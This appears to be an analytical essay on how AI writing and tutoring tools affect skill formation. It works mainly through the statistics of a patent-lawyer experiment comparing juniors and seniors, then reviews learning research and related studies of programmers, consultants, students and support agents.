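A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that the work through which people develop expertise is "invisible in the work product". Two junior analysts may hand in equally good memos even though one spent hours working through the analysis and the other only edited a draft written by AI.

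Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, accept that AI raises productivity, particularly among novices, but write that its effect on the skills people need to supervise AI "remains unclear". A support manager who sees newcomers resolve a third more problems an hour can't tell from that alone whether they have learned to solve those problems or are passing on the assistant's answers.

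## Work done without AI: seniors improved and juniors did not

At the end of the three months, the 91 remaining lawyers corrected a flawed patent draft without AI. Seniors who had used InFlow scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who had not. Park reports that juniors who had used it did no better on average, and that their scores spread out toward both the top and the bottom. Autor's term "skill-disequalizer" depends on the contrast between seniors and juniors, which is much less certain than the seniors' gain.

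If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.45 SD would move the median senior to about the 67th percentile. A randomly chosen senior who had used the tool would have about a 62% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen senior who had not.

The figure is slightly higher than the gains for drafts written with AI, but it is not directly comparable to them, because a standard deviation in redlining may represent a larger or smaller difference in quality than one in drafting.

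### The flawed draft

The researchers modeled the redlining exercise on how patent lawyers check each other's documents. According to Park, lawyers look for exaggerated assertions that could defeat the patent in court and for narrowing words like "must".

A flawed draft for the travel mug might contain these four sentences or phrases:

| Text in the draft | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The ring must be made of silicone." | A rival could use rubber and argue that the patent does not cover it. |
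| "The lid never leaks under any conditions." | A rival whose lid leaks slightly could argue that it is not the lid in the patent. |
| "The gasket of claim 1" | Claim 1 mentions only a ring, so the reader cannot tell which part this is. |
| "A travle mug" | The spelling is wrong, but the protection is the same. |

Any careful reader would catch the spelling mistake, and many would notice the stray gasket. The problems in the first two sentences are harder to catch because the sentences sound like confident technical writing. To see them, a reader has to imagine how an opponent would use the sentences years later. A good redline would change "must be made of silicone" to "may be made of silicone or another elastic material", and a good comment would explain why.

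The lawyers' scores therefore combine several abilities. Someone who tidies every sentence but misses "must" could score well on clarity and badly on enforceability, and end up with the same average as someone who fixes the legal problems but leaves clumsy prose. If the seniors improved mostly on enforceability and strategic ambiguity, that would be good evidence of better legal judgment, but a gain mostly in clarity might mean only that three months with a writing tool had made them better editors.

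### The precision of the two results

The rough calculation used for the drafting scores also works here, again assuming a standard deviation of 1 in each group and making no statistical adjustments. The standard error of AI's effect is √(1/7 + 1/17), or about 0.45, for juniors and √(1/22 + 1/45), or about 0.26, for seniors. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is √(0.45² + 0.26²), or about 0.52.

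| Effect on redlining | Control | Treatment | Estimate (SD) | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 22 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.26 | −0.06 to 0.96 |
| Juniors | 7 | 17 | about 0 | 0.45 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| Seniors' effect minus juniors' effect | – | – | about 0.45 | 0.52 | −0.57 to 1.47 |

The range for seniors just includes zero, so this simple comparison does not quite rule out chance. A more careful analysis might, for example by comparing lawyers within each firm to remove the effect of any differences in training between firms. Adjustments like this would need to account for about 22 percent of the variation in seniors' scores to bring the bottom of the range up to zero, which is plausible.

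The true gain may still be smaller than 0.45 SD, because small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Suppose the true gain is 0.2 SD and the margin of error, after adjustments, is 0.4 SD. A positive estimate will then be statistically significant only if it is above 0.4 SD, which is twice the true gain.

The result for juniors is far less precise. The data are compatible with a gain as large as the seniors' and with a loss of the same size. If AI had raised juniors' skill by 0.45 SD, an experiment of this size would still have found no gain, or a loss, about one time in six.

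The main reason is that the control group had only seven juniors. Replacing one average lawyer among them with someone who scores 2 SD higher would raise their average by 0.29 SD. That alone could offset a respectable gain among the juniors with AI.

### Why the two results do not establish a difference

Google Research wrote that AI's effects on learning at work "depend on seniority", which means that the effects differ between juniors and seniors. Finding a clear effect in one group and no clear effect in the other is not enough to establish that difference.

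For example, a company might try the same training course in a large office and a small one. In the large office, test scores rise by 5 points, with a margin of error of 4. In the small office, they rise by 3 points, with a margin of error of 9 because fewer people were tested. The company can conclude that the course worked in the large office, but can't be sure that it worked in the small one. But the two gains differ by only 2 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the company has no good evidence that the course works better in large offices.

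The patent experiment has the same problem. The effects on seniors and juniors are about 0.45 SD apart, and the standard error of the difference is 0.52, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance even if AI had helped both groups equally.

Researchers can test the difference directly by analyzing all the lawyers together and estimating how much AI's effect changes with seniority (an interaction). The analysis can include adjustments, but they would have to account for about 80 percent of the variation in scores for a difference of 0.45 SD to be distinguishable from chance. That is probably impossible here, because between a quarter and a little over a third of the variation comes from the graders' taste and error, which a lawyer's firm and experience can't predict.

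The difference would be larger if juniors with AI had scored well below those without it. In the simple comparison, they would have had to score almost 0.6 SD lower for the difference to be clear, and "no average gain" would be an odd description of a loss that large.

Researchers could settle the question with a much bigger experiment. They would need about 700 lawyers to take the test, half of them junior and two-thirds using AI, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 SD. With the registered maximum of 350 lawyers and no dropouts, the chance would have been only about 50%.

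Autor planned from the start to compare lawyers with different levels of experience, but did not predict in the public plan whether juniors or seniors would learn more. Such a prediction would have made the result more convincing.

The evidence still favors Autor's view somewhat, enough to take it seriously. From these numbers, someone who began with no opinion would put the odds at about four to one that AI helped seniors' redlining more than juniors'. That leaves about a one-in-five chance that AI helped juniors more and so narrowed the gap in skill.

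In the remark Lichtenberg quoted, Autor also made a weaker claim, that the results challenge the idea that AI is an "automatic skill equalizer". The experiment supports this claim better, because juniors showed no visible gain on the redlining test even though their drafts had improved.

### The spread of the juniors' scores

Google's summary includes separate histograms of the redlining scores for juniors and seniors. High and low scores were both more common among juniors who had used AI than among those who had not.

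If AI had the same effect on every junior, their scores would shift by the same amount and the spread would not change. Since the average effect was near zero, a real widening would mean that AI helped some juniors and held others back. AI would then have made juniors' skills less equal, whatever it did to the gap between juniors and seniors.

But small groups can give this impression by chance. The highest and lowest of seven scores from a bell curve are on average about 2.7 SD apart, compared with about 3.6 SD for 17 scores from the same curve. So even if the tool had no effect, the histogram for the 17 juniors with AI would usually extend further in both directions than the one for the seven without it.

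The standard deviation is a fairer measure to compare because it does not grow with group size in this way. If the scores follow bell curves, the standard deviation among juniors with AI would need to be about 2.3 times that among juniors without it for the difference to be statistically significant in a conventional test.

Even a large split in AI's effect on juniors would increase the standard deviation by much less than that. Suppose AI raised half the juniors by 0.5 SD and lowered the other half by the same amount. If the split were unrelated to how good they already were, the standard deviation would rise from 1 to about 1.12. If the stronger half gained and the weaker half lost, it would rise to about 1.43. With 24 juniors, either increase would be hard to distinguish from chance.

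The histograms also cannot show which juniors benefited. The group ranges from new lawyers to those with almost seven years in practice, with only three or four people per year of experience. The low scores might have come from beginners, from experienced juniors who had relied on InFlow instead of thinking for themselves, or from people who would have scored badly anyway.

### Dropouts and the missing early test

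About a third of the lawyers left before the redlining test, at nearly the same rate in both groups. Removing one or two of the 62 lawyers in the treatment group would make the rates equal. Even if those were the group's best performers, the group's average would fall by only about 0.05 SD.

This check does not rule out that different kinds of lawyers left each group, which matters most among juniors. For example, if two weak juniors had left the control group, the remaining seven would be stronger on average than the original nine, and the juniors with AI would look worse by comparison.

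Some lawyers also stopped very late. Seven fewer lawyers completed the redlining than the second draft, with two fewer in the control group and five fewer in the treatment group. The two tasks shared a four-hour limit, so some of the seven may have run out of time.

The shared time limit could have helped seniors in particular, because any time InFlow saved on the draft is more useful to someone who knows what to look for. With an extra half hour, a senior might find two more legal errors, while a junior might reread sentences that already seem fine. Autor planned to have lawyers report how long they spent on each part of the work, which would show whether seniors with AI spent longer on the redlining.

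The original plan included an early redlining test, which would have reduced several of these doubts. With seven juniors in one group and 17 in the other, their average scores before the experiment would typically have differed by about 0.36 SD by chance. The margins of error allow for this, but an early score would have let the researchers correct for it.

The first draft cannot serve as a baseline because the treatment group wrote it with InFlow. The experiment therefore has no score for what those lawyers could do alone at the beginning.

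An early test would also have made the estimates more precise. If early and final scores had a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the early score would cut the standard errors by a fifth, from 0.45 to 0.36 for juniors and from 0.52 to about 0.42 for the difference between juniors and seniors. Even then, a difference of 0.45 SD would not have been clear.

When a test uses only one flawed draft, a lawyer who happens to know the technology has an advantage, and one who misreads the invention loses points throughout. The researchers had planned a second draft, which would have reduced the effect of this luck.

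### The task, the tool and the three months

Redlining resembles seniors' usual work, but that cannot explain why seniors who had used InFlow did better than seniors who hadn't, since both groups had similar jobs. The resemblance could explain why juniors showed no gain, if what they learned was about writing.

A third drafting task, with AI forbidden for everyone, would have tested this. Only the control group ever drafted without AI, so the experiment may lack the result that matters most for juniors' daily work.

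The difficulty of the test is an unlikely explanation for the juniors' lack of improvement, because their scores were spread out and some did well. If nearly all of them had scored near the bottom of the scale, a modest improvement would not have shown up.

Nordqvist cautions that the experiment tested one custom tool and that three months is too short to establish effects over a career. Studying only one profession also limits the results. Patent lawyers are unusually well qualified when they start, with training in both law and a technical field. Trainees in a job that requires less preparation might depend on AI more, or might learn more from it because they have more basics left to learn.

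Three months is also short compared with the time it takes to become a good reviewer. Suppose a junior's redlining improves steadily by 1 SD over seven years of ordinary practice. Three months would then add about 0.04 SD, or about 0.14 SD if beginners learn four times as fast. Even if AI had stopped juniors from learning altogether, the experiment would almost certainly not have detected it.

At the steady pace in this example, the seniors' gain of 0.45 SD would equal about three years of ordinary progress for a junior. That is a lot for experienced lawyers to learn in three months from a writing tool. Perhaps they learned something from InFlow that was unusually useful for this test, such as a habit of checking each part of a document for consistency. The estimate may also be too high.

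### Failing to gain and losing skill

The experiment had a single test, at the end, so it did not measure growth in skill. The result is easy to misread as showing that the juniors' skill did not grow, as Park wrote in the title of the Korean summary.

The table shows several ways the same junior's three months could have gone. The junior would have started with a score of 2.5 on the graders' five-point scale.

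| What happened | Final score without AI access | Final score with AI access | Effect of AI | Change for the junior with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both learned equally | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Neither learned | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| AI slowed learning | 2.8 | 2.6 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| AI eroded skill | 2.8 | 2.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The average result for juniors fits the first two rows best, but we can't tell from the experiment which of the two is correct. In the first row, the junior with AI learned as much as anyone else, and an employer would have little to worry about.

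In the third row, AI does harm, but the junior still ends up more skilled than before. Only the fourth row shows deskilling. The averages show no sign of either, but the margin of error is too wide to rule them out. If the wider spread of scores is real, some juniors did worse than they would have without AI, but they may still have improved over the three months.

The claim that seniors improved needs the same caution. Seniors with AI could have scored higher because seniors without it put less effort into a long test of a product they had not received.

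Scientific American reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey does not show how many people have lost skills, but the magazine also reports evidence that deskilling is beginning in medicine, computer science and other fields.

In the patent experiment, the seniors had the most skill to lose, and those who had used AI did better on the test than those who had not. But they may never have stopped practicing the skill the test measured. The researchers suggest that seniors normally review drafts without AI. If so, three months with InFlow might have changed how they wrote but left much of their reviewing unchanged.

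## Why experience might decide who learns from AI

The patent experiment is too small to establish that AI helped seniors' redlining more than juniors'. If it did, something that comes with experience must affect what people learn from working with AI. Autor thinks it is the understanding seniors already had. Research on practice, memory and teaching offers other explanations, and one well-known finding seems to predict the opposite pattern.

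### Comparing the AI's text with a mental model

In Autor's explanation, a lawyer with a mental model of patents can compare the AI's text with that model and learn from the difference, while someone without such a model has nothing to compare the text with.

Suppose a junior and a senior are both working on the travel mug, and InFlow gives each the same dependent claim: "The mug of claim 1, wherein the ring is permanently attached to the lid." The inventor said only that the ring is attached to the lid.

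The senior would have written "attached to the lid", so the word "permanently" stands out. With that word, the claim would not cover a rival's mug whose ring comes off for washing. The senior deletes it and from then on checks InFlow's drafts for similar words.

The junior thinks a ring that stays in place is better, so "permanently" looks like careful drafting. Seeing nothing wrong, the junior keeps the word and learns nothing. The patent office is unlikely to object that a claim is narrower than it needs to be. The mistake may matter only years later, if a court finds claim 1 invalid and the client has to rely on this claim.

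The example also shows a gap in the explanation. A senior who spots "permanently" at once already had the skill, and gains at most a useful habit from deleting the word. To learn more, the senior must sometimes get a suggestion better than what he or she would have written. For example, InFlow might suggest a separate claim to the lid alone, which would cover rivals who sell replacement lids. A senior who had not thought of this could see immediately why it is valuable and use the idea for other products. A junior might keep the same claim and have an equally good draft, but could not apply the idea elsewhere without understanding the claim's purpose.

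Years in practice are only a rough guide to who has a good mental model. According to *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experience alone does not form one; people have to notice the relevant evidence, settle on a rule, act on it, see the result and revise the rule. A lawyer who has drafted patents for ten years but rarely hears how they fared in court may have a worse model than a fourth-year associate with a demanding supervisor.

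If Autor is right, lawyers who understood patents better at the start should have learned more from InFlow, whatever their seniority. Google Research reported a wider spread of scores among juniors with AI, which may fit this prediction, but nobody tested the lawyers' understanding at the start. Other advantages of seniority, such as confidence or authority to reject a draft, could have produced the same averages.

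Long experience does not always protect people's skills either. Scientific American describes a Polish study in which endoscopy specialists lost some of their unaided skill after working with AI.

### Practice in reviewing and practice in writing

The seniors may have gained simply because correcting InFlow's text for three months gave them extra practice for the final test, which also used an AI-written draft.

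However, juniors with AI also saw AI-written text every day, so extra practice should have helped them too. It would not have helped if they accepted most of the text without correcting it. They may instead have become better at reviewing but lost practice in writing, so that the two effects canceled out. The average score fits both explanations equally well.

Cline argues that writing matters more for juniors than reviewing does. An associate who has written forty motions to dismiss has an intuition for them that nobody can get from reading forty good ones. Writers have to retrieve knowledge, find the gaps in it and commit to a position, while reviewers work on material that someone else has organized. AI moves juniors to reviewing too early, before writing has given them the judgment they need to review well.

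In the illustration, a junior who writes the claim alone has to choose a verb for how the ring meets the lid. "Attached", "bonded" and "seated" each cover different mugs, so the junior has to consider what each would include. If InFlow has already written the sentence, the junior may never think about this.

Cline goes further and claims that, for learning, a competent AI draft is "worse than no draft at all". The claim is based on theories of learning, with no data on lawyers. If it held in the patent experiment, juniors with AI should have fallen behind the others. Their average shows no sign of that, though the test could have missed even a large loss.

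The practice explanation, unlike Autor's, implies that experts get worse at a task when they stop doing it. Cline cites a 2010 study of airline pilots by Matt Ebbatson and colleagues, in which manual flying skill depended on recent hands-on flying rather than total career hours. If drafting works the same way, a senior worker who leaves all first drafts to AI will become worse at writing them, even with an excellent mental model. The patent experiment did not test this.

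### The effort of producing an answer

People remember material better when they produce it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave some participants a word and the first letter of a synonym, such as "rapid" and "f", and had them come up with "fast". Others read the complete pair. Those who had produced the second word remembered it better. In 2007, Sharon Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 studies of the effect and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations.

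The generation effect is one of several "desirable difficulties", a term the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced in 1994 for conditions that make practice harder but improve learning. Another is testing oneself instead of rereading. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either read it again or write down what they remembered.

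| Time of final test | Recalled after rereading | Recalled after practicing recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes later | 81% | 75% |
| 1 week later | 42% | 56% |

Rereading gave better results after five minutes but worse results a week later, so anyone who judged the two methods by the early results would have chosen the wrong one. A firm that judges an AI tool only by the drafts it helps produce could make a similar mistake.

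According to Brookings, experts learned by working through cases unaided and being corrected, rather than by being told the answer. A reply to Autor in *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues, calls this effort "productive struggle". A Thomson Reuters column on law adds that a confidently worded first draft hides the alternatives a lawyer would otherwise have considered.

But lost effort should affect seniors too. A senior who lets InFlow write a paragraph also skips composing it, yet seniors with the tool scored higher than those without. Lost effort can explain this only if seniors still did the mental work. Perhaps they had a wording in mind before they read InFlow's, as the senior did with "attached to the lid". Or perhaps InFlow took over only routine writing from which they had nothing left to learn.

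Difficulty also helps only people who can overcome it. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork wrote in 2011 that a difficulty becomes undesirable if the learner lacks the background to respond to it successfully. A new lawyer who stares at a blank page for two hours and writes a poor claim may learn little, at least until someone corrects it.

Most research on the generation effect concerns memory for words and facts. Redlining also requires judgment about how an opponent might read a sentence, so the average effect of 0.40 SD does not predict how much skill a lawyer loses by leaving the writing to AI. The patent experiment cannot measure that loss, partly because no group of lawyers wrote their own text and used InFlow only to critique it. Such a group would have had the tool's feedback while still doing the writing.

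### Why guidance might be expected to help juniors most

Research on teaching suggests that juniors should have learned more from InFlow than seniors did. Beginners usually learn a complicated procedure faster from worked examples, which show a problem with its full solution, than from trying to solve problems alone. People can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once, so a beginner searching for a solution has little attention left for learning the method.

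The advantage of studying worked examples shrinks as people learn and can reverse, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples* (2001), Slava Kalyuga and colleagues taught trade apprentices about relay circuits. At first, apprentices who studied worked examples learned more than those who solved problems. With further training the advantage disappeared, and eventually solving problems worked better. Experienced learners already know the method, so reading each step takes attention without teaching them anything.

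If InFlow's drafts work like worked examples, they should have helped juniors learn but done little for seniors' learning, or even hindered it. The averages in the patent experiment suggest the opposite, though there are several ways to reconcile the two.

A worked example usually shows the steps that lead to the answer. InFlow's claim about the ring shows only the answer, not the other possible wordings or what each would cover. It may also be wrong. Teachers check their examples, but a junior who studies "permanently attached" as a model of good drafting will learn a mistake.

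People also read examples and AI drafts for different reasons. A student studies an example because there is nothing else to do with it, but a lawyer can put an AI draft into the document and go on to the next task without studying it.

Some of the juniors had practiced for several years and may have been past the beginner stage, when examples help most. Those without AI could still get guidance from old patents and senior colleagues. If InFlow replaced some conversations with those colleagues, the juniors who had the tool may have ended up with worse guidance.

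Seniors may have used InFlow more for feedback on their own work than for examples. Such feedback can teach even an expert something, because it is specific to what that person wrote.

The expertise reversal effect also complicates the case for struggling alone. Cline supports that case with a 2006 article by Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark, which he reads as showing that effortful, unguided exploration is part of building expertise. But the article, *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, argues that novices need strong guidance until they know enough to manage without it.

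Ouhao Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller proposed in 2015 that the right teaching method depends on the material. In their mathematics experiments, students learned simple, separate items better by producing answers themselves, but learned better from worked examples when they had to consider many connected parts at once. Patent claims are closer to the second kind of material, because changing one word can affect several other claims. So juniors probably do need examples, but with explanations.

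An experiment by He and colleagues shows that beginners in medicine can learn from AI. They taught 576 medical novices at a large Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first of two studies, they randomly assigned novices to have AI help during training, the diagnostic task, both or neither. Novices who trained with AI were more accurate afterward, even when they worked without it. In the second study, novices who had AI help in an earlier part of the task also did better after it was removed.

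These novices did not have long experience reading scans, so Autor's condition that only people with established mental models learn from AI cannot hold for every task. The type of help probably matters. The AI estimated how likely a scan was to show cancer and could highlight the features behind its estimate, so a novice could connect what was visible with the diagnosis. He and colleagues contrast this with tools that give a complete solution. Tsipursky's *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (2026) describes a similar difference in school mathematics, where a chatbot that gave answers hurt later exam scores and a guided tutor did not.

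It is harder to learn this way from a patent claim than from a scan, because the reader can't see most of the reasons for the claim's wording. If InFlow had added a note that "permanently" excludes removable rings, the junior could have learned the same lesson as the senior.

### How people use the tool

Seniors and juniors may also have used InFlow differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues studied 20 professionals working with AI. Experts more often divided a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated the work, copied the result and checked it only superficially. A study this small can show that these patterns exist, but not how common they are.

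Lawyers could use InFlow to critique their own text or to write for them. Autor planned recurring surveys of how they used the tool and how they rated their own skill. If seniors mostly used it for critique and juniors mostly had it write for them, that would help explain the results. It would not prove that this difference caused the results, because the lawyers chose how to use the tool.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives the most detailed evidence on how the way people use AI relates to what they learn. They recruited 52 programmers, most early in their careers, who regularly used the Python programming language but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several jobs at once. All of them wrote two short pieces of code with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading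 code and finding errors.

The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the others averaged 67 percent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and practice habits, reports this as a 17 percent reduction, but the drop is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score without AI. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70 times in 100. The *p*-value was 0.010, so if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 100. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

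AI also did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some participants spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. Participants without AI typically ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out how to fix them. This may be one reason they learned more, since an error can show people where their understanding is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

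| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Began alone, then handed over the work | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 65% or more |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% or more |

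People who asked for explanations learned far more than those who delegated. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that participants chose how to work. Someone who already understands a little about running several jobs at once can ask a good question about it, and would probably also have done better on the quiz without AI. The groups were also small, with two to seven people each, which adds to the uncertainty.

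Even the people who used AI well scored about the same as the average programmer without it. Shen and Tamkin's results therefore suggest how juniors might avoid learning less, but they don't explain why senior lawyers with AI learned more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes an experiment that did find a gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 people a supervised test without AI, and those who had previously been given an AI assistant scored 0.27 SD higher than those who had not. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, though they too had chosen how to use it.

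Shen and Tamkin did not compare beginners with experts, so their experiment cannot test Autor's explanation directly. It does suggest that general experience is not enough to protect learning. The participants knew Python, but they still learned less when they used AI to do something new in it. A senior patent lawyer who moved from mechanical inventions to biotechnology might be in a similar position.

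Juniors may delegate for sensible reasons. Suppose a junior chooses the right wording 80 percent of the time and the AI 95 percent of the time. A junior who can't tell when the AI is wrong will do best on each claim by accepting its version. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that deferring to advice that is usually right is rational each time, but removes the practice through which people become experts. A senior who is right 97 percent of the time has a reason to keep thinking. Ma and colleagues also found that people who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to finish less of the task, which is a drawback for a junior with a deadline.

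Motivation can change how much people think for themselves. *The Capability Transfer* reports an experiment in which people suspended judgment 35 percent of the time without AI but only 1 percent of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. Paying them for accuracy made them suspend judgment more often and answer more accurately. The researchers concluded that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability. But they chose questions on which the advice was almost always wrong, and people may behave differently with a tool that is usually right.

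This explanation overlaps with Autor's, because a person needs some understanding of a task to divide it into parts or ask useful questions about it. Mental models might affect learning mainly by changing how people use AI. If so, training juniors to use it as seniors do would help only those who know enough to follow the method.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more by assigning how lawyers use AI as well as whether they use it. All the lawyers would first take a drafting test and a redlining test without AI. Researchers would then divide both juniors and seniors among four groups for several months. The first group would work without AI, and the second would start from AI drafts. The third would write their own version before seeing the AI's, and the fourth would get AI drafts with a reason for each important choice of words. Everyone would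 then repeat both tests.

If lost effort is the main problem, both junior and senior lawyers should learn more by writing first than by starting from AI drafts. If juniors mainly lack the knowledge to judge what they read, writing first would help them less. They would notice that the AI wrote "permanently attached" where they wrote "attached", but might conclude that the AI's version was better. The drafts with reasons should then help them most, which would also fit research on worked examples. If the results depend on practice, juniors who start from AI drafts should fall behind more in drafting than in redlining.

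Comparing juniors with seniors under two conditions would take about 700 lawyers, and four conditions would take more. Law students and newly hired programmers are easier to recruit in such numbers, but studying them could only show which methods help beginners. Researchers would still need experienced lawyers to find out why the seniors improved.

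## What other experiments found when AI was removed

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the best evidence comes from studies that let people use AI and then tested them without it. Few such studies are rigorous. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) surveyed 20 papers for randomized experiments with a group that had no AI, a test without AI and a usable effect size. Only four qualified, and their estimates ranged from a loss of 0.19 standard deviations (SD) to a gain of 0.42 SD.

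The studies below can show whether using AI leaves people more or less able to work alone. Most of them tested students or beginners, so only a few can show whether experience changes that effect.

### Consultants doing data science

In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had Boston Consulting Group consultants attempt data science tasks (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). More than 60 percent had never coded or knew only the basics. Of the 573 consultants who began, 487 finished. About half had a short lesson on prompting and could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4. The others had a lesson of the same length on using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant then spent up to 90 minutes on each of two tasks, drawn at random from three: cleaning data with Python code, answering questions about statistics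 and predicting football results.

Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. Scores were measured against the firm's own data scientists. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well.

A five-question test is a crude measure of what the consultants learned. One question was about the probability of getting heads three times in a row, which a consultant could easily get wrong even after learning a lot about cleaning data. The control group had also spent up to three hours learning from other sources, so equal scores could mean that both groups learned the same amount. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers wrote that consultants retained "little to no knowledge" once they lost ChatGPT.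 The data support only the weaker claim in the newer version, that there is "no evidence" that ChatGPT users knew more than the others.

### Students practicing mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss in learning in an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

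Each class practiced in one of three ways. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, an open chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same GPT-4 model but had instructions to give hints and withhold the full answer. The table shows the average share of available marks that students earned, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as earlier grades.

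| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot (GPT Base) | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor (GPT Tutor) | 65% | 32% |

The open chatbot group scored 17 percent lower on the exam than the control group, a widely quoted figure that equals about 5 percentage points, or 0.2 SD. The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not change exam scores, and the margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.08 SD.

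The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that when the researchers sent the open chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each problem, it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. But its mistakes do not seem to explain the loss. Faulty logic, the most common kind, did not clearly lower students' scores on the matching exam problems. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch", copying answers they had not worked out.

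Bastani and colleagues also measured how AI affected the spread of scores. Both chatbots narrowed it during practice, which fits the claim that AI evens out performance. In the exam, which students took without AI, the researchers found no significant effect on the spread in either direction. The narrowing therefore did not persist, but there was also no evidence that AI had made skills more unequal.

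The main weakness is that students took the exam right after practice, so it measured what they had learned in a single session. A student who copied answers might have caught up later by doing homework.

### Ten minutes with an answer machine

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found both effects after sessions of only 10 to 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments and analyzed results from 1,058. In the first two experiments, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Half or slightly more had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solution, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The third experiment did the same with reading passages from practice material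 for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

| Experiment | Correct after using AI | Correct without AI throughout | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the loss is probably too high. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to leave out people who could not do basic fractions, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions, which also covered failed attention checks, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the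 gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6.

Participants may have done worse partly because they tried less hard. In all three experiments, the increase in skipped problems was about half as large as the shortfall in correct answers, although in the second experiment the extra skipping could have been due to chance. Participants were paid the same whether their answers were right or wrong, so someone irritated at losing the assistant had little reason to work through a fraction by hand, even if they could. Liu and colleagues consider giving up a harm in its own right, because people learn difficult skills by persisting. They tested people immediately and acknowledge that they cannot say whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

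### Customer-support agents during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer-support agents suggests that AI can build skill, contrary to Autor's claim. The agents' AI assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, so they had to answer customers without its suggestions. During outages about a month after getting the assistant, agents handled chats hardly faster than before they had it. After about three months, they were faster even during outages. In the published version, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the researchers interpret this as evidence that AI helped workers learn.

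The agents who improved were those who had followed the assistant's suggestions most closely in their first month. Those who had often ignored it were no faster during outages, even after months of access. The researchers suggest that agents learn by trying the assistant's advice and seeing how customers react. For example, an agent might learn that asking two more questions at the start saves ten minutes later, and keep asking them when the software is down.

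This evidence is less secure than a randomized experiment because outages were rare and the researchers could not choose when they happened. Compared with chats before the agents had the assistant, chats were roughly 10 to 15 percent shorter when it was working and 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages. Agents are unlikely to have worked better without the tool than with it, so customers may have had simpler problems during outages. The researchers also measured only how long these chats lasted, because they did not know which ones ended with the problem solved.

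### College students learning a new topic

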